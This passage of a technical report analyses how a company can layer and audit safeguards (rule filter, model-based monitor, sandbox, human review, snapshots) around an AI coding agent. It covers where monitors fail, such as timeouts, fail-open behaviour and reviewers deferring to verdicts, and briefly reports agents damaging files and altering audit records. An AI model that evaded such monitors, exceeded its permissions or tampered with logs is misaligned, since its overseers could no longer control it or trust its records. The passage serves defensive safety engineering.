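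Correlated failures make a system safer when every layer is necessary, but riskier when any one layer is enough. Suppose three layers each fail 1% of the time. If all three are necessary, the system fails 2.97% of the time when failures are independent and 1% when they coincide completely. If any one is enough, the system fails once in a million times when failures are independent and 1% of the time when they coincide completely. Bensalem and colleagues say that assuming independence gives a cautious estimate when layers share a language model. That is correct for their design, but the same assumption would dangerously underestimate the risk that backup safeguards all fail.

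The paper sets out a position and doesn't test a finished system. Estimating the probabilities is an open problem, partly because each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones. The estimates also need redoing whenever the model changes.

### Separate models to build, defend and test

Ghanem considers software that one AI model writes, a second reviews and a third attacks to find flaws. If all three models come from the same family, the reviewer may overlook the kinds of flaw the writer tends to produce. Using different companies or teams doesn't solve this if they license the same model.

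Ghanem proposes comparing the reviewer's miss rate on the writer's flaws with its miss rate on flaws from other sources. Suppose the writer leaves a flaw in 10% of programs, and the reviewer misses 20% of flaws from elsewhere but 50% of the writer's. If their errors were independent, 2% of programs would pass review with a flaw, but 5% do. The ratio of the two miss rates is 2.5, and a ratio of 1 would indicate independence. The coding company could calculate the same ratio for its monitor, using dangerous commands from its own agent and from unrelated agents. It would have to repeat the test whenever either model changed.

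This is the most practical of the four designs for checking independence, but Ghanem reports no new experiment and only hypothesizes that all three roles fail together. Separating the models also can't correct a mistake in what they were asked to do, such as the faulty deletion policy in the earlier example. Ghanem therefore has people decide what the system should do, answer for the results and keep the ability to stop it. None of this requires them to approve every action.

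Ghanem bases the amount of human involvement in each action mainly on how serious and reversible the harm would be. An agent can make reversible changes within preset limits, and people check a sample afterwards. A person should approve serious or irreversible actions one at a time, if there is time to review them properly.

### How often reviewers catch dangerous actions

Anthropic reported that by August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported earlier. Most of those commands were probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that people look harder at a whole plan than at one command in a long series.

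Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems.

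People do better in some settings. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. Some of the seven were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people approved. But 12 of the 34 participants in this group also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

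In another group, a monitor referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A third group wrote rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

The company's earlier calculation assumed that a reviewer stops 90% of dangerous deletions. If 4% get past the filter and the monitor, the reviewer has to stop at least 87.5% of those to meet the 0.5% limit. Overall, 1.6% of dangerous deletions would get through at the rate in Yan's first group, and 3.5% at the rate in Anthropic's test.

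Neither group closely resembles an engineer protecting his own database. Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was using the test to justify replacing prompts with its monitor. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. The company can count on a 90% catch rate only if it has measured that rate.

### Workload

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The monitor's rate didn't change. Fatigue or habit may explain the decline, but testers missed about 83% even at the start, so shorter sessions alone wouldn't have made them reliable.

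*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a guard that refers actions to a reviewer who tires. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of actions, after which his reliability falls by two percentage points per action until it reaches 20%. When that number is 25, referring all 125 actions in the test lets 57% of the dangerous ones through. Referring 64% of the actions lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though the guard wrongly approves some of those it doesn't refer. Unnecessary referrals have the same effect whether they come from a badly tuned guard or from somebody trying to wear the reviewer out.

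Turan assumed the reliability curve rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows that more review can make a system less safe, but not at what point. In Yan's study, participants who received 10 prompts blocked slightly less than those who received 18, so a lighter workload didn't help at these low numbers.

None of these studies establishes how many actions a reviewer can safely handle. In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each, which is hardly enough time to work out what an unfamiliar command does to a database. If a proper check takes two minutes, 50 checks take an hour and 40 minutes. The company should plan for well under 50 in a session, given the decline Anthropic found, and measure its own reviewers before allowing more.

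Experienced users may also supervise differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that they approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can work when a long task is going wrong gradually, but a deletion that takes a second is over before the user can stop it. Frequent approval isn't good evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that it may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a tool shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as a reason to stop asking.

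### The effect of a machine's recommendation

A reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict first may simply repeat it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read breast scans with an AI suggestion beside each one. Deliberately wrong suggestions cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

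Suppose a code reviewer were affected as much as the very experienced radiologists. The monitor misses 17% of dangerous deletions. If the reviewer missed 17.7% of those without seeing the monitor's verdict, 3.0% of all dangerous deletions would get past both. If seeing a "safe" verdict raised his miss rate to 54.5%, 9.3% would get through, about three times as many, even though his skills were the same.

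Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether people defer too much to machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. But in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both people at the US Military Academy and members of the public rejected correct machine advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. That is also a problem for the company, because a reviewer who distrusts the monitor may release a command it correctly stopped. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds conflicting research on whether time pressure makes people defer more.

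Expertise and a personal stake probably help reviewers avoid deferring too much to AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found excessive deference and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. But the radiologists were experts too, so the company can't assume that an experienced engineer will avoid the problem.

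### When review counts as a separate safeguard

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which prevents failures, from oversight, which mostly detects failures and helps to repair them. They warn that a person whose job is to approve a computer's decisions may provide only "a veneer of human oversight". Whether human review adds protection depends on what reviewers see, when they see it and whether they can act on it.

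| Arrangement | How the company should count it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer sees only commands that the monitor flags | No protection against the monitor's misses |
| The reviewer sees every production command, with the monitor's verdict or a summary by the same model | Part of the monitor, unless tests with wrong verdicts and summaries show otherwise |
| The reviewer sees every production command and its likely effects, and decides before seeing the verdict | A separate safeguard, at its measured catch rate |
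| The reviewer reads a log afterwards | A separate safeguard only for harm that someone can still undo |

To measure the catch rate, the company can plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands among the real ones. Some should be ones the monitor has already missed, because the reviewer is there to catch those. Ghanem also recommends planting errors to keep reviewers alert, since people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. With about ten dangerous deletions a year, an engineer could otherwise go weeks without seeing one.

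Asking people to decide before they see a machine's answer has reduced over-reliance in other experiments. Ghanem treats its benefit for reviewing AI-written software as untested. It takes little effort to adopt, and the company can test it by comparing how often reviewers catch planted commands with and without the verdict on display.

### What stacking safeguards costs

Each added safeguard can also stop harmless work. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 harmless commands a day, and a person spends two minutes on each false alarm. Anthropic's monitor wrongly stops 0.4% of harmless commands with both stages and 8.5% with only the fast first stage. Assume the rule filter wrongly stops 2%, independently of the monitor. The miss rates for the combinations use the same error correlation as the company's earlier 4% figure.

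| Safeguards | False alarms a day | Time spent on them | Dangerous commands missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, both stages | 4 | 8 minutes | 17% |
| Monitor, both stages, and filter | 24 | 48 minutes | 4% |
| Monitor, first stage only | 85 | 2 hours 50 minutes | 6.6% |
| Monitor, first stage only, and filter | 103 | Almost 3½ hours | 2% |

At $90 an hour, the reviewer's time costs about $12 a day in the first row and $310 in the last. Adding the filter to the full monitor works better than making the monitor stricter, since it gives a lower miss rate with fewer than a third as many false alarms.

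The extra alarms can also cancel the benefit. Suppose the reviewer can release anything the monitor stops. In the earlier example with both stages, he wrongly released 10% of the dangerous commands he saw, so 25.3% of all dangerous commands got through. The stricter first stage misses fewer dangerous commands, but it sends him 85 false alarms a day instead of four. If the extra work makes him wrongly release more than 20% of the dangerous commands he sees, the company is worse off with the stricter monitor.

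The company can reduce the reviewer's workload by letting the monitor block commands without asking the reviewer. In Claude Code, the agent is told about the block and usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. This works for routine commands, but wrongly blocking an urgent repair to production might cause damage, so someone has to be available to overrule the monitor.

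If two monitors each take three seconds, running them one after the other adds 100 minutes of waiting per 1,000 commands, while running them side by side adds 50. Voting adds more delay when the models have to exchange several rounds of messages. Running four similar models on every command costs about four times as much as running one. Anthropic's two-stage design limits the expense because most commands never reach the slower second stage.

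Some companies already reserve the most demanding checks for the riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who block the most dangerous commands with fixed rules and leave the rest to the monitor. At the software company Gusto, agents' requests to outside tools pass through a separate checkpoint, and one engineer turns off automatic approval and checks every command by hand when he works on production systems. The accounts show that such combinations are workable, but without miss rates they don't show how safe the combinations are.

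For its customer database, the coding company could start with an account that can't delete tables and a snapshot that someone has practised restoring. When a task needs a deletion, an engineer could approve the whole plan and grant permission for that task alone. He would review a few plans a week instead of hundreds of commands a day. If he left the permission in place by mistake, the snapshot would still protect most of the data. The company should use separate credentials for changing the permission and erasing snapshots, so that losing control of one wouldn't disable both safeguards.

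## Operating while a safeguard is out of service

Suppose that, in the arrangement just described, the job that takes the database snapshots stops working. The agent still can't delete a table without an engineer's permission, so no data disappears. But if an engineer now leaves that permission in place by mistake, a bad deletion could destroy every record added since the last good snapshot. The design could survive either failure alone, but it has no spare protection until someone repairs the snapshots.

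Once failure f has happened, the company has to check whether it could survive another failure, g, which in the earlier notation means that m(h, S ∖ (D(f) ∪ D(g))) ≤ L(h) for every g. A design that meets the single-failure criterion can still fail this test, because the criterion removes only one D(f) at a time. If the design fails the test, the operators have to repair the safeguard quickly, find a substitute or stop the work that makes the safeguard necessary.

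### Permitted outage times in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's technical specifications, which are part of its operating licence, list the equipment that must work in each operating mode, from full power to refuelling. When any of this equipment is out of service, the operators have a fixed time to repair it. If they can't, they must put the plant in a safer state, usually by reducing power or shutting down.

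The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980) calls the time a plant may run with a safeguard out of service "a temporary relaxation of the single failure criterion". Under its model specifications, a plant that needs two emergency diesel generators may run for 72 hours with only one. Most time limits cover a single outage, because there are too many combinations to list. A general rule covers combinations without their own limits. If both containment spray systems in a pressurised-water reactor are out, for example, the operators have one hour to stop the chain reaction and another 36 hours to bring the reactor to cold shutdown.

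A part counts as operable only if everything it relies on, such as power and cooling water, also works. So the coding company's monitor is out of service when the action log stops supplying the user's messages, even if the monitor keeps returning verdicts. Under the letter, a plant also may not keep running when one set of equipment has lost a power source and something in the other set is out for an unrelated reason. Similarly, before the company relies on its filter during a monitor outage, it should check that the filter and everything the filter relies on are working.

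Regulators first set the time limits by engineering judgement and later adjusted them using risk calculations. The limits vary widely. Specifications for the Vermont Yankee plant, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), allowed one diesel generator to be out for seven days if the cooling systems connected to the other one worked. The NRC also prepared a change that would let some plants have one train (one of the redundant sets) of containment spray out for seven days instead of 72 hours. In guidance that Bašić and Vrbanić quote, the IAEA adds that plants should assess the cumulative effect of outages. Otherwise, a part that breaks every week could stay within its limit each time and still be out for much of the year.

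Shutting down carries risks too. In one set of changes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives operators 24 hours for repairs when they discover that both redundant trains of certain systems are out, so that they can avoid an immediate shutdown. The limit is eight hours for one type of relief valve, and operators can't use either allowance if they took the second train out on purpose. American rules had frequently required a full cold shutdown, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2007) prepared changes that would use risk to choose the end state for one reactor type. Finland requires plants to analyse cases where changing the reactor's state might be riskier than making the repair in its current state. The company has the same problem if a safeguard fails halfway through a database migration, so its plan for each migration should specify where the agent can safely stop.

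### Allowing for maintenance as well as a failure

A plant can avoid most of this time pressure by having another spare. Finland's N+1 criterion requires a safety function to work even if any one component fails, and its N+2 criterion requires it to work even if another component is out for repair or maintenance at the same time. Finnish plants must meet N+2 for the systems that remove heat from the reactor after shutdown, but a backup system of a different design need only meet N+1.

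In Britain and China, analysts of nuclear plants combine a single failure with the worst maintenance arrangement that the plant's rules permit, according to Bašić and Vrbanić's 2015 comparison. Canada does the same but allows justified exceptions. One exception is for work that takes less time than the plant can go without the affected function, as with cooling for stored spent fuel. The United States relies more on limiting how long equipment may be out of service.

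How many units a plant needs depends on how much of the job each one can do:

| Arrangement | After one failure | After one failure during maintenance on another unit |
|---|---|---|
| Two units, each able to do the whole job | One left, enough | None left |
| Three units, each able to do the whole job | Two left, enough | One left, enough |
| Three units, each able to do half the job | Two left, enough | One left, not enough |
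| Four units, each able to do half the job | Three left, enough | Two left, enough |

The number of units alone therefore doesn't determine whether an arrangement meets N+2, since one three-unit arrangement does and the other doesn't. Four half-size units also meet it, with less total capacity than three full-size ones. Bašić and Vrbanić point out that the extra unit lets a plant keep running during long repairs, so the choice is partly economic.

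For the company, a unit that can do the whole job would be a set of safeguards that meets the 0.5% limit on its own. Neither the filter nor the monitor comes close to meeting that limit alone, and copies of the same monitor wouldn't count as separate units. The cheapest useful spare is probably a second trained reviewer, who can take over when the first is ill or on holiday.

### Thirty minutes on the power grid

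Grid operators have much less time to make the network secure again after a loss. In August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reports that investigators faulted the Ohio utility FirstEnergy for failing to return its system to a safe state within thirty minutes of the first event.

*Transmission Operations*, a standard from the North American grid reliability body NERC, now requires operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. Under NERC's standards, each operating limit that protects the wider network has a maximum time for which an operator may exceed it. Operators must also warn their neighbours of any planned outage of monitoring equipment, and of unplanned outages that last 30 minutes or more.

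The deadlines are short because a second loss can spread through a grid before anyone has time to respond. A coding agent can also delete a database table in a second, so the company can't count on reacting after the next failure. But the company can usually stop its agent with little disruption, whereas grid operators can't turn off a region's electricity to make a repair easier.

### Rules for the coding agent

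The company could define two working modes. In production mode, the agent may change live systems under a plan that an engineer has approved. This mode requires all four original safeguards and working snapshots. In development mode, the agent edits and tests code in an isolated copy and has no credentials for production. It needs the sandbox, and either the filter or the monitor. The company might then set these rules:

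| Safeguard lost | Production work | Development work |
|---|---|---|
| Rule filter | Stops at once | Continues for one working day with the monitor |
| Model-based monitor | Stops at once | Continues for one working day with the filter |
| Sandbox | Stops at once | Stops at once |
| Human review | Commands wait for another reviewer | Continues without a time limit |
| Database snapshots | Continues for 24 hours, then stops | Continues without a time limit |

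The times are only examples, but the earlier calculations explain why they differ. If the filter, the monitor or the reviewer were out of service, production work would exceed the 0.5% limit. A reactor with one working diesel generator can still supply its emergency power, so the 72-hour grace period covers only the loss of a spare. The company would have no such spare, so it shouldn't allow itself any grace period.

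Losing the snapshots is closer to losing a diesel generator. The other safeguards still keep the miss rate at 0.4%. With ten attempted dangerous deletions a year, the chance that one gets through in a particular 24 hours is about one in 9,000. The company would still be exposed to a second failure during that time, so it should take a snapshot by hand before any planned deletion.

The company could justify longer outages by averaging the risk over a year. If 0.4% of dangerous deletions normally get through and 1.34% get through when the monitor is out, the average stays within 0.5% if outages total no more than about 39 days a year. But this assumes that dangerous commands arrive evenly and that nothing else fails. Guidelines from the British utility Nuclear Electric, which Bašić and Vrbanić describe, address this weakness by limiting the risk at any moment as well as the average. For some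 cooling systems, maintenance shouldn't make a failure more than ten times as likely at any point. The company gets similar protection by applying its 0.5% limit at every moment.

Software should enforce these rules, because an engineer will be tempted to extend a deadline during an urgent task. One way is to give the agent production credentials that expire after a few minutes, and to renew them only while checks show that every required safeguard is working. If the checking program breaks, the credentials expire and production work stops.

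### When the monitor doesn't answer

A safeguard fails closed if an action can't go ahead without its check, and fails open if the action goes ahead unchecked. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a filter that fails open. If the Azure OpenAI filter is down or takes too long, the customer's request "still completes without content filtering". The response carries the normal code for success, and the only sign of trouble is an error message inside the filtering results, so a customer whose software doesn't look there won't know that the filter didn't run.

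Other systems fail closed. A user of OpenAI's agent-building tool reported in *Guardrails Error omni-mod-internal-t returns 503 Service Unavailable* (June 2026) that a workflow ran normally until a safety check, then failed because the service behind the check was unavailable. Some products let the customer choose. *Guardrail Behavior*, the documentation for the AISIX gateway, describes settings that normally determine what happens when a check can't finish.

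A slow monitor is harder to handle than one that is clearly down. DigitalOcean's *Guardrails Service Disruption Impacting Customers* (2025) describes an incident in which a cloud provider's safety checks became slow enough to disrupt its customers. Someone has to decide how long a command should wait for the monitor and what happens when that time runs out. If nobody decides beforehand, the system may use a software library's default, or an engineer with an urgent repair to make may choose.

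Failing open can matter even if timeouts are rare overall, because long, complicated commands may take a monitor longer to judge and may also be more likely to do damage. If one dangerous command in ten timed out and went through unchecked, the monitor's miss rate would rise from 17% to about 25%, even if almost no ordinary commands timed out.

If the monitor doesn't respond to a production change within a set time, say 30 seconds, the company should block the command and tell the engineer why. A command that only reads a file in development can safely run anyway, with a note in the log. If the monitor often times out, blocking commands will stop useful work and give engineers a reason to avoid the monitor. The company should count timeouts and treat the monitor as out of service when they exceed a set number in an hour.

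### Updates as planned outages

When the company updates the monitor's model or instructions, or changes the filter's rules, it creates a planned outage, because it replaces a safeguard it has tested with one it hasn't. The new version may be better, but the outage lasts until the company has tested it.

The NRC's 1980 letter asks plants to check their records before taking a component out of service, to make sure the remaining equipment meets the specifications. Grid operators must have the authority to approve planned outages of their monitoring equipment. The company should likewise let whoever is responsible for the agent's production access refuse or postpone an update, for instance while the usual reviewer is away. It should also change one safeguard at a time.

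Software has an advantage over pumps here because the old and new versions can run side by side. The company can keep using the old monitor's decisions while the new monitor evaluates the same commands, along with test commands that it should block. Once the new version passes, the company switches to it and keeps the old one ready in case of trouble. If the vendor doesn't offer both versions at once, production work has to wait for the tests.

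Some updates arrive without warning, as Yang found when an older Claude model answered in place of a newer one. The company should suspend production work whenever its records show an unexpected model version. It also needs regular tests, because those records won't show a change the vendor makes without changing the version name.

### Failures that nobody notices

FirstEnergy's control room shows what can happen without such tests. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) found that operators received no new alarms after 14:14, but took more than 90 minutes to suspect that the alarm software had failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* criticised the utility for having no procedures for telling operators whether their monitoring tools were working. When an alarm system is silent, it may have failed or there may be nothing to report, and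 the same is true of a monitor that has stopped flagging an AI agent's actions.

Failures at AI developers have gone unnoticed for much longer. For example, Anthropic's test environments had an internet connection for months before anyone discovered it.

The downtime from silent failures is easy to estimate. Suppose a safeguard fails silently λ times a year, and the company tests it every T years. A failure is equally likely at any point between tests, so on average it lasts T/2 years before a test finds it. The safeguard is therefore down for about λT/2 of the time, if λT is small. With two failures a year and monthly tests, this is 2 × (1/12) / 2, or about 8%. If the same failures raised an alarm and took four hours each to repair, the safeguard would be down only 0.09% of the time.

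The table assumes that the filter and the monitor each fail silently twice a year, independently of each other, and that the company tests both on the same day. The last column uses the earlier miss rates, including that of a reviewer who stops 90% of what reaches him.

| Time between tests | Share of time each safeguard is down unnoticed | Dangerous deletions that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
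| One month | 8.3% | 0.65% |
| One week | 1.9% | 0.45% |
| One day | 0.3% | 0.41% |

Monthly tests put even the average above the limit of 0.5%. Weekly tests bring it below the limit, and testing a monitor daily or hourly takes very few resources. Five commands that the monitor should block are enough to check whether it has started approving everything. A healthy monitor with a 17% miss rate would miss all five only about once in 7,000 checks, if its misses were independent. Detecting a gradual decline takes more commands. Out of 50, a healthy monitor would miss eight or nine, while one whose miss rate had risen to 40% would miss about 20.

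The company can also stagger its tests of the two safeguards. If it tests both on the same day each month, both are down together about 0.9% of the time. Testing one at the start of the month and the other in the middle lowers this to about 0.6%, without any extra tests. Finland's rules require plants to specify how they stagger their tests as well as how often they run them.

The formula covers only failures that the test can detect. If the company sends the same five commands every time, the monitor may keep blocking those while missing new kinds of dangerous command. For such a failure, T is the time until somebody changes the test or something goes wrong, so the company should regularly replace its test commands with ones the monitor hasn't seen. The company must still assume that any failure no practical test would reveal has already happened.

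## Auditing whether a deployment meets the criterion

An auditor has to remove the monitor, the filter and any settings file that several safeguards share, one at a time, and measure what gets past the remaining safeguards. This shows whether the company would stay within its 0.5% limit after losing any one of them. The few test commands that the company sends its monitor each day show only that the monitor still blocks obvious dangers.

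### Checking what is running

The auditor first compares the grid of safeguards and their dependencies with the live system, because the company's engineers probably drew up the grid partly from memory. For each safeguard, she records which model version it uses, which rules are loaded, where it runs and which credentials can change it. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest checking this kind of inventory against systems the company keeps for other purposes, such as its store of passwords and keys. A credential that appears in the store but not in the grid may reveal a shared component that nobody listed.

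An auditor needs to check more than a component's name and version. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded, so an inventory could have listed the right package while most of its protection was missing. The auditor can count the rules that the company's filter has loaded, then send one command for each to see whether that rule fires.

It is harder to check where a vendor's model came from. The auditor can read the version label on each reply, but usually only the vendor knows whether two of its products share a base model. If the vendor won't tell her, she should assume they do. This step can expose an unlisted dependency or a wrong version, but it can't prove the grid is complete.

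### Removing one thing at a time

Next, the auditor makes an isolated copy of the deployment, including the database. She should check every route out of the copy before disabling anything, then disable the items on the failure list one by one. In the 2026 accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, the usual safeguards were off while the test environments could still reach the internet.

Suppose she revokes the monitor's key to simulate a vendor outage. According to the grid, the filter, the sandbox and the reviewer should keep working, and production commands should wait. If the reviewer's summaries also disappear because the summary tool uses the same key, she has found another member of D(f). She also notes whether anyone received an alert.

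Switching a safeguard off imitates only one way it can fail. To imitate a monitor that approves everything, the auditor can replace the monitor with a small program that always answers "allow". Another program can block everything, or wait a minute before replying. To imitate a flaw in the base model, she has to replace the model everywhere the company uses it, including in the summary tool. To test a mistake in the deletion policy, she can put the mistake into the copy's rules, instructions and reviewer guidance, then see whether anything still stops the deletion.

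If the safeguards work separately, the auditor can run the harmful commands once and record every safeguard's verdict, instead of rerunning the commands after each removal. For any set of safeguards that might remain, she can then count the harmful commands that all of them missed. Yang used recorded verdicts in this way to work out what a filter or a fourth monitor would add. This method doesn't work when one safeguard uses another's output, as when a reviewer sees the monitor's verdict, so those combinations need a live test.

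### What a successful backup test leaves open

A removal test shows that the remaining safeguards worked on the day of the test. American nuclear regulators are wary of inferring more from a similar test. When a part fails, a plant may test an identical part and, if it works, argue that the failure was isolated. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains why the agency gives no credit for such a test when it estimates how serious the failure was.

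In one of the NRC's examples, an emergency diesel generator failed to start because paint had stuck two rods in its fuel system. Nobody had recently painted the other generator, but the NRC still treated the failure as one that could have affected both, because it blamed the plant for not checking that equipment worked after maintenance. The requirement to check applied to both generators, and on a different schedule the painters might have painted both before anyone noticed the problem.

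Plant analysts have often disputed this approach. The NRC concedes that it can overestimate or underestimate the risk, partly because the agency's figures for shared failures combine many causes. The reasoning still applies to the coding company. Suppose the company installs updates from two monitor vendors without checking them, and one update breaks its monitor while the other vendor's monitor passes its test. The second monitor may have passed only by luck. The auditor should add "an unchecked update breaks both monitors" to the failure list and test the remaining safeguards without either monitor.

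### Hard cases that nobody has seen

Each time the auditor removes a safeguard, she needs to measure how many harmful commands get past the rest. That number depends heavily on which commands she tests. Of the 129 dangerous actions that developers used to tune Yang's filter, none was missed by both the filter and a monitor, so those actions couldn't show which pair was best.

The company can't rely on its agent's real mistakes for a large test, because at ten dangerous deletions a year, collecting 600 would take sixty years. It has to write or generate most of the cases, and they should resemble what the agent might propose.

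Including more hard cases makes shared weaknesses easier to find, but it also raises the measured miss rate. Suppose a tenth of dangerous deletions look like routine maintenance. A random sample of 600 would include only about 60 of these, although they may account for most of the joint misses. The auditor could instead test 300 disguised deletions and 300 obvious ones, then give the disguised group a weight of one tenth when calculating the overall rate. The weight is an estimate, so she should also report each group's miss rate separately.

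Someone also has to decide which commands are harmful. For Yang's unfamiliar collection, an independent person relabelled all 224 candidate cases without seeing the original labels and disagreed with 31 of them. The project team dropped those 31 cases. Dropping them made the remaining labels more reliable, but it may also have removed some of the hardest cases, since a command that is hard for people to label may also be hard for a monitor. The company could instead ask a third person to settle such disagreements.

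The wording of a test can reveal the answer. Of the 560 descriptions that accompanied dangerous actions in Yang's test, 126 contained a word that revealed the danger. In the unfamiliar collection, a DeepSeek monitor missed no dangerous actions when it saw the descriptions and five when it didn't, or seven if "review" counted as a miss.

The monitor's verdicts can also depend on how commands are submitted. When Yang submitted a sample of cases one at a time instead of in batches of ten, about 10% of the verdicts changed. The auditor should therefore send commands in the same form and with the same surrounding information as the company does in production.

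The auditor needs new cases because developers can write a rule for any case they have seen. If she gives the company the commands that got through so it can fix the problem, she should replace them before the next audit. She should also include harmless commands, because safeguards that block everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

### How many cases the limit requires

Suppose the auditor sends n harmful commands and none gets past the remaining safeguards. If their true joint miss rate is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

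(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 129 clean cases, the upper limit is about 2.3%, more than four times what the company allows. It takes about 600 clean cases to show that the rate is below 0.5%, and about 3,000 to show it is below 0.1%. The earlier figure of 920 cases for the 0.5% limit was for 99% confidence.

If some commands get through, the auditor needs a larger test to reach the same conclusion:

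| Joint misses found | Cases needed to show less than 2% | Less than 0.5% | Less than 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 240 | 950 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 310 | 1,260 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 520 | 2,100 | 10,500 |

The auditor should choose the number of cases and the number of misses she will accept before she starts. If she kept adding cases until the result looked good, the 95% figure would no longer hold.

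A deployment can meet its limit and still fail the test. In the earlier example, 0.4% of dangerous deletions get through when every safeguard is working. The company would have a 9% chance of passing a 600-case test that allows no misses. With about 14,000 cases, it would still have only about a 50% chance of showing that its rate is below 0.5%. If its true rate were 0.1%, it would pass the 600-case test 55% of the time. It is therefore easier to design for a rate well below the limit than to prove that a rate just below it is good enough.

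A longer list of failures doesn't require a stricter test for each one. The deployment passes only if it stays within the limit after every failure, so if even one true rate is above the limit, it has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a longer list also gives a good deployment more chances to fail the audit by chance. Each hazard also needs its own cases, since 600 deletions can't be used to estimate how often customer records leak.

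Human review takes the longest to test. The reviewer needs to see only those of the 600 commands that the filter, the monitor or both have missed, which is about 160 at the miss rates in the earlier example. If the company plants five a day among his ordinary work, the test takes more than six weeks.

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent samples of what the agent might propose, so six hundred rewordings of one deletion provide little more evidence than one case.

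An auditor should compare the measured joint miss rate directly with the limit, rather than multiplying the safeguards' individual miss rates when a test finds no correlation between their misses. A small test can easily overlook a correlation that matters. Suppose the filter misses 6% of dangerous commands and the monitor misses 10%. If their misses are independent, there is a 46% chance that none of 129 dangerous commands gets past both. If they miss twice as many commands together as independence predicts, that chance is still 21%. Finding no joint misses is therefore weak evidence of independence. Even with 560 actions, none of Yang's pairs passed the stricter test for independence.

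### Repeating the audit after a change

The result applies only to the system that the auditor tested. A new model version, a different rule, a new tool for the agent or edited instructions can change the result. Yang's records list the same version of Claude Opus in two rounds of testing, but it missed 48 dangerous actions in one and 72 in the other, after Yang had changed the instructions and how the cases were delivered.

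After a change, the auditor has to repeat only the parts of the audit that the change could affect. If the company replaces the monitor's model, her result for the loss of the monitor is still valid, provided that no other safeguard used the old model or uses the new one. She has to reassess the loss of the filter, because the monitor was one of the safeguards that remained in that case. She also has to check whether the new model has created a dependency that wasn't in the grid.

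The company should repeat the audit from time to time even if it has changed nothing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safeguards can become less effective as attackers develop new ways around them. The agent's work may also change, so that last year's cases no longer resemble the commands it proposes.

### Who controls the auditor and the evidence

Even if a company runs every test correctly, outsiders may have little reason to trust the result, because the company's own staff might have chosen the cases or someone might have edited the logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit on who controls the auditor and who could have altered the evidence, as well as on their scale of shared components.

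| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Who could still alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people or agent under review | The agent itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | The operator or provider that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | A provider that invents a record before anyone signs it |
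| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | Someone who compromises the secure hardware |

An ordinary log that the agent can't edit gets grade 1. To reach grade 2, the company signs each entry and regularly deposits a digital fingerprint of the log with an outside witness, so that if anyone later edits the log, it no longer matches the fingerprint. For grade 3, the records have to come from secure hardware that can prove which code it ran, though this doesn't show that the code behaved correctly.

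Agents altered some records in the Hugging Face incident, and an audit that relied on such records would get grade 0 for its evidence.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander call this the weakest-link rule. A single weakness is enough to let someone get a good report they don't deserve, whether it is a compliant auditor, a blind spot the auditor shares with the system, or a log that is easy to change. If a regulator appointed the auditor, the audit would get grade 3 for control, but it would get 0 overall if she used the company's model to judge the agent's own account of what it did.

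Their protocol has seven steps, each with an output that an outsider can check:

| Step | What the auditor does | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Lists the agents, tools and credentials, including those of any AI auditor | Compare the list with the key store and gateway settings |
| 2. Control | Records who pays for, hosts and can instruct each party | Read the contracts and payment records |
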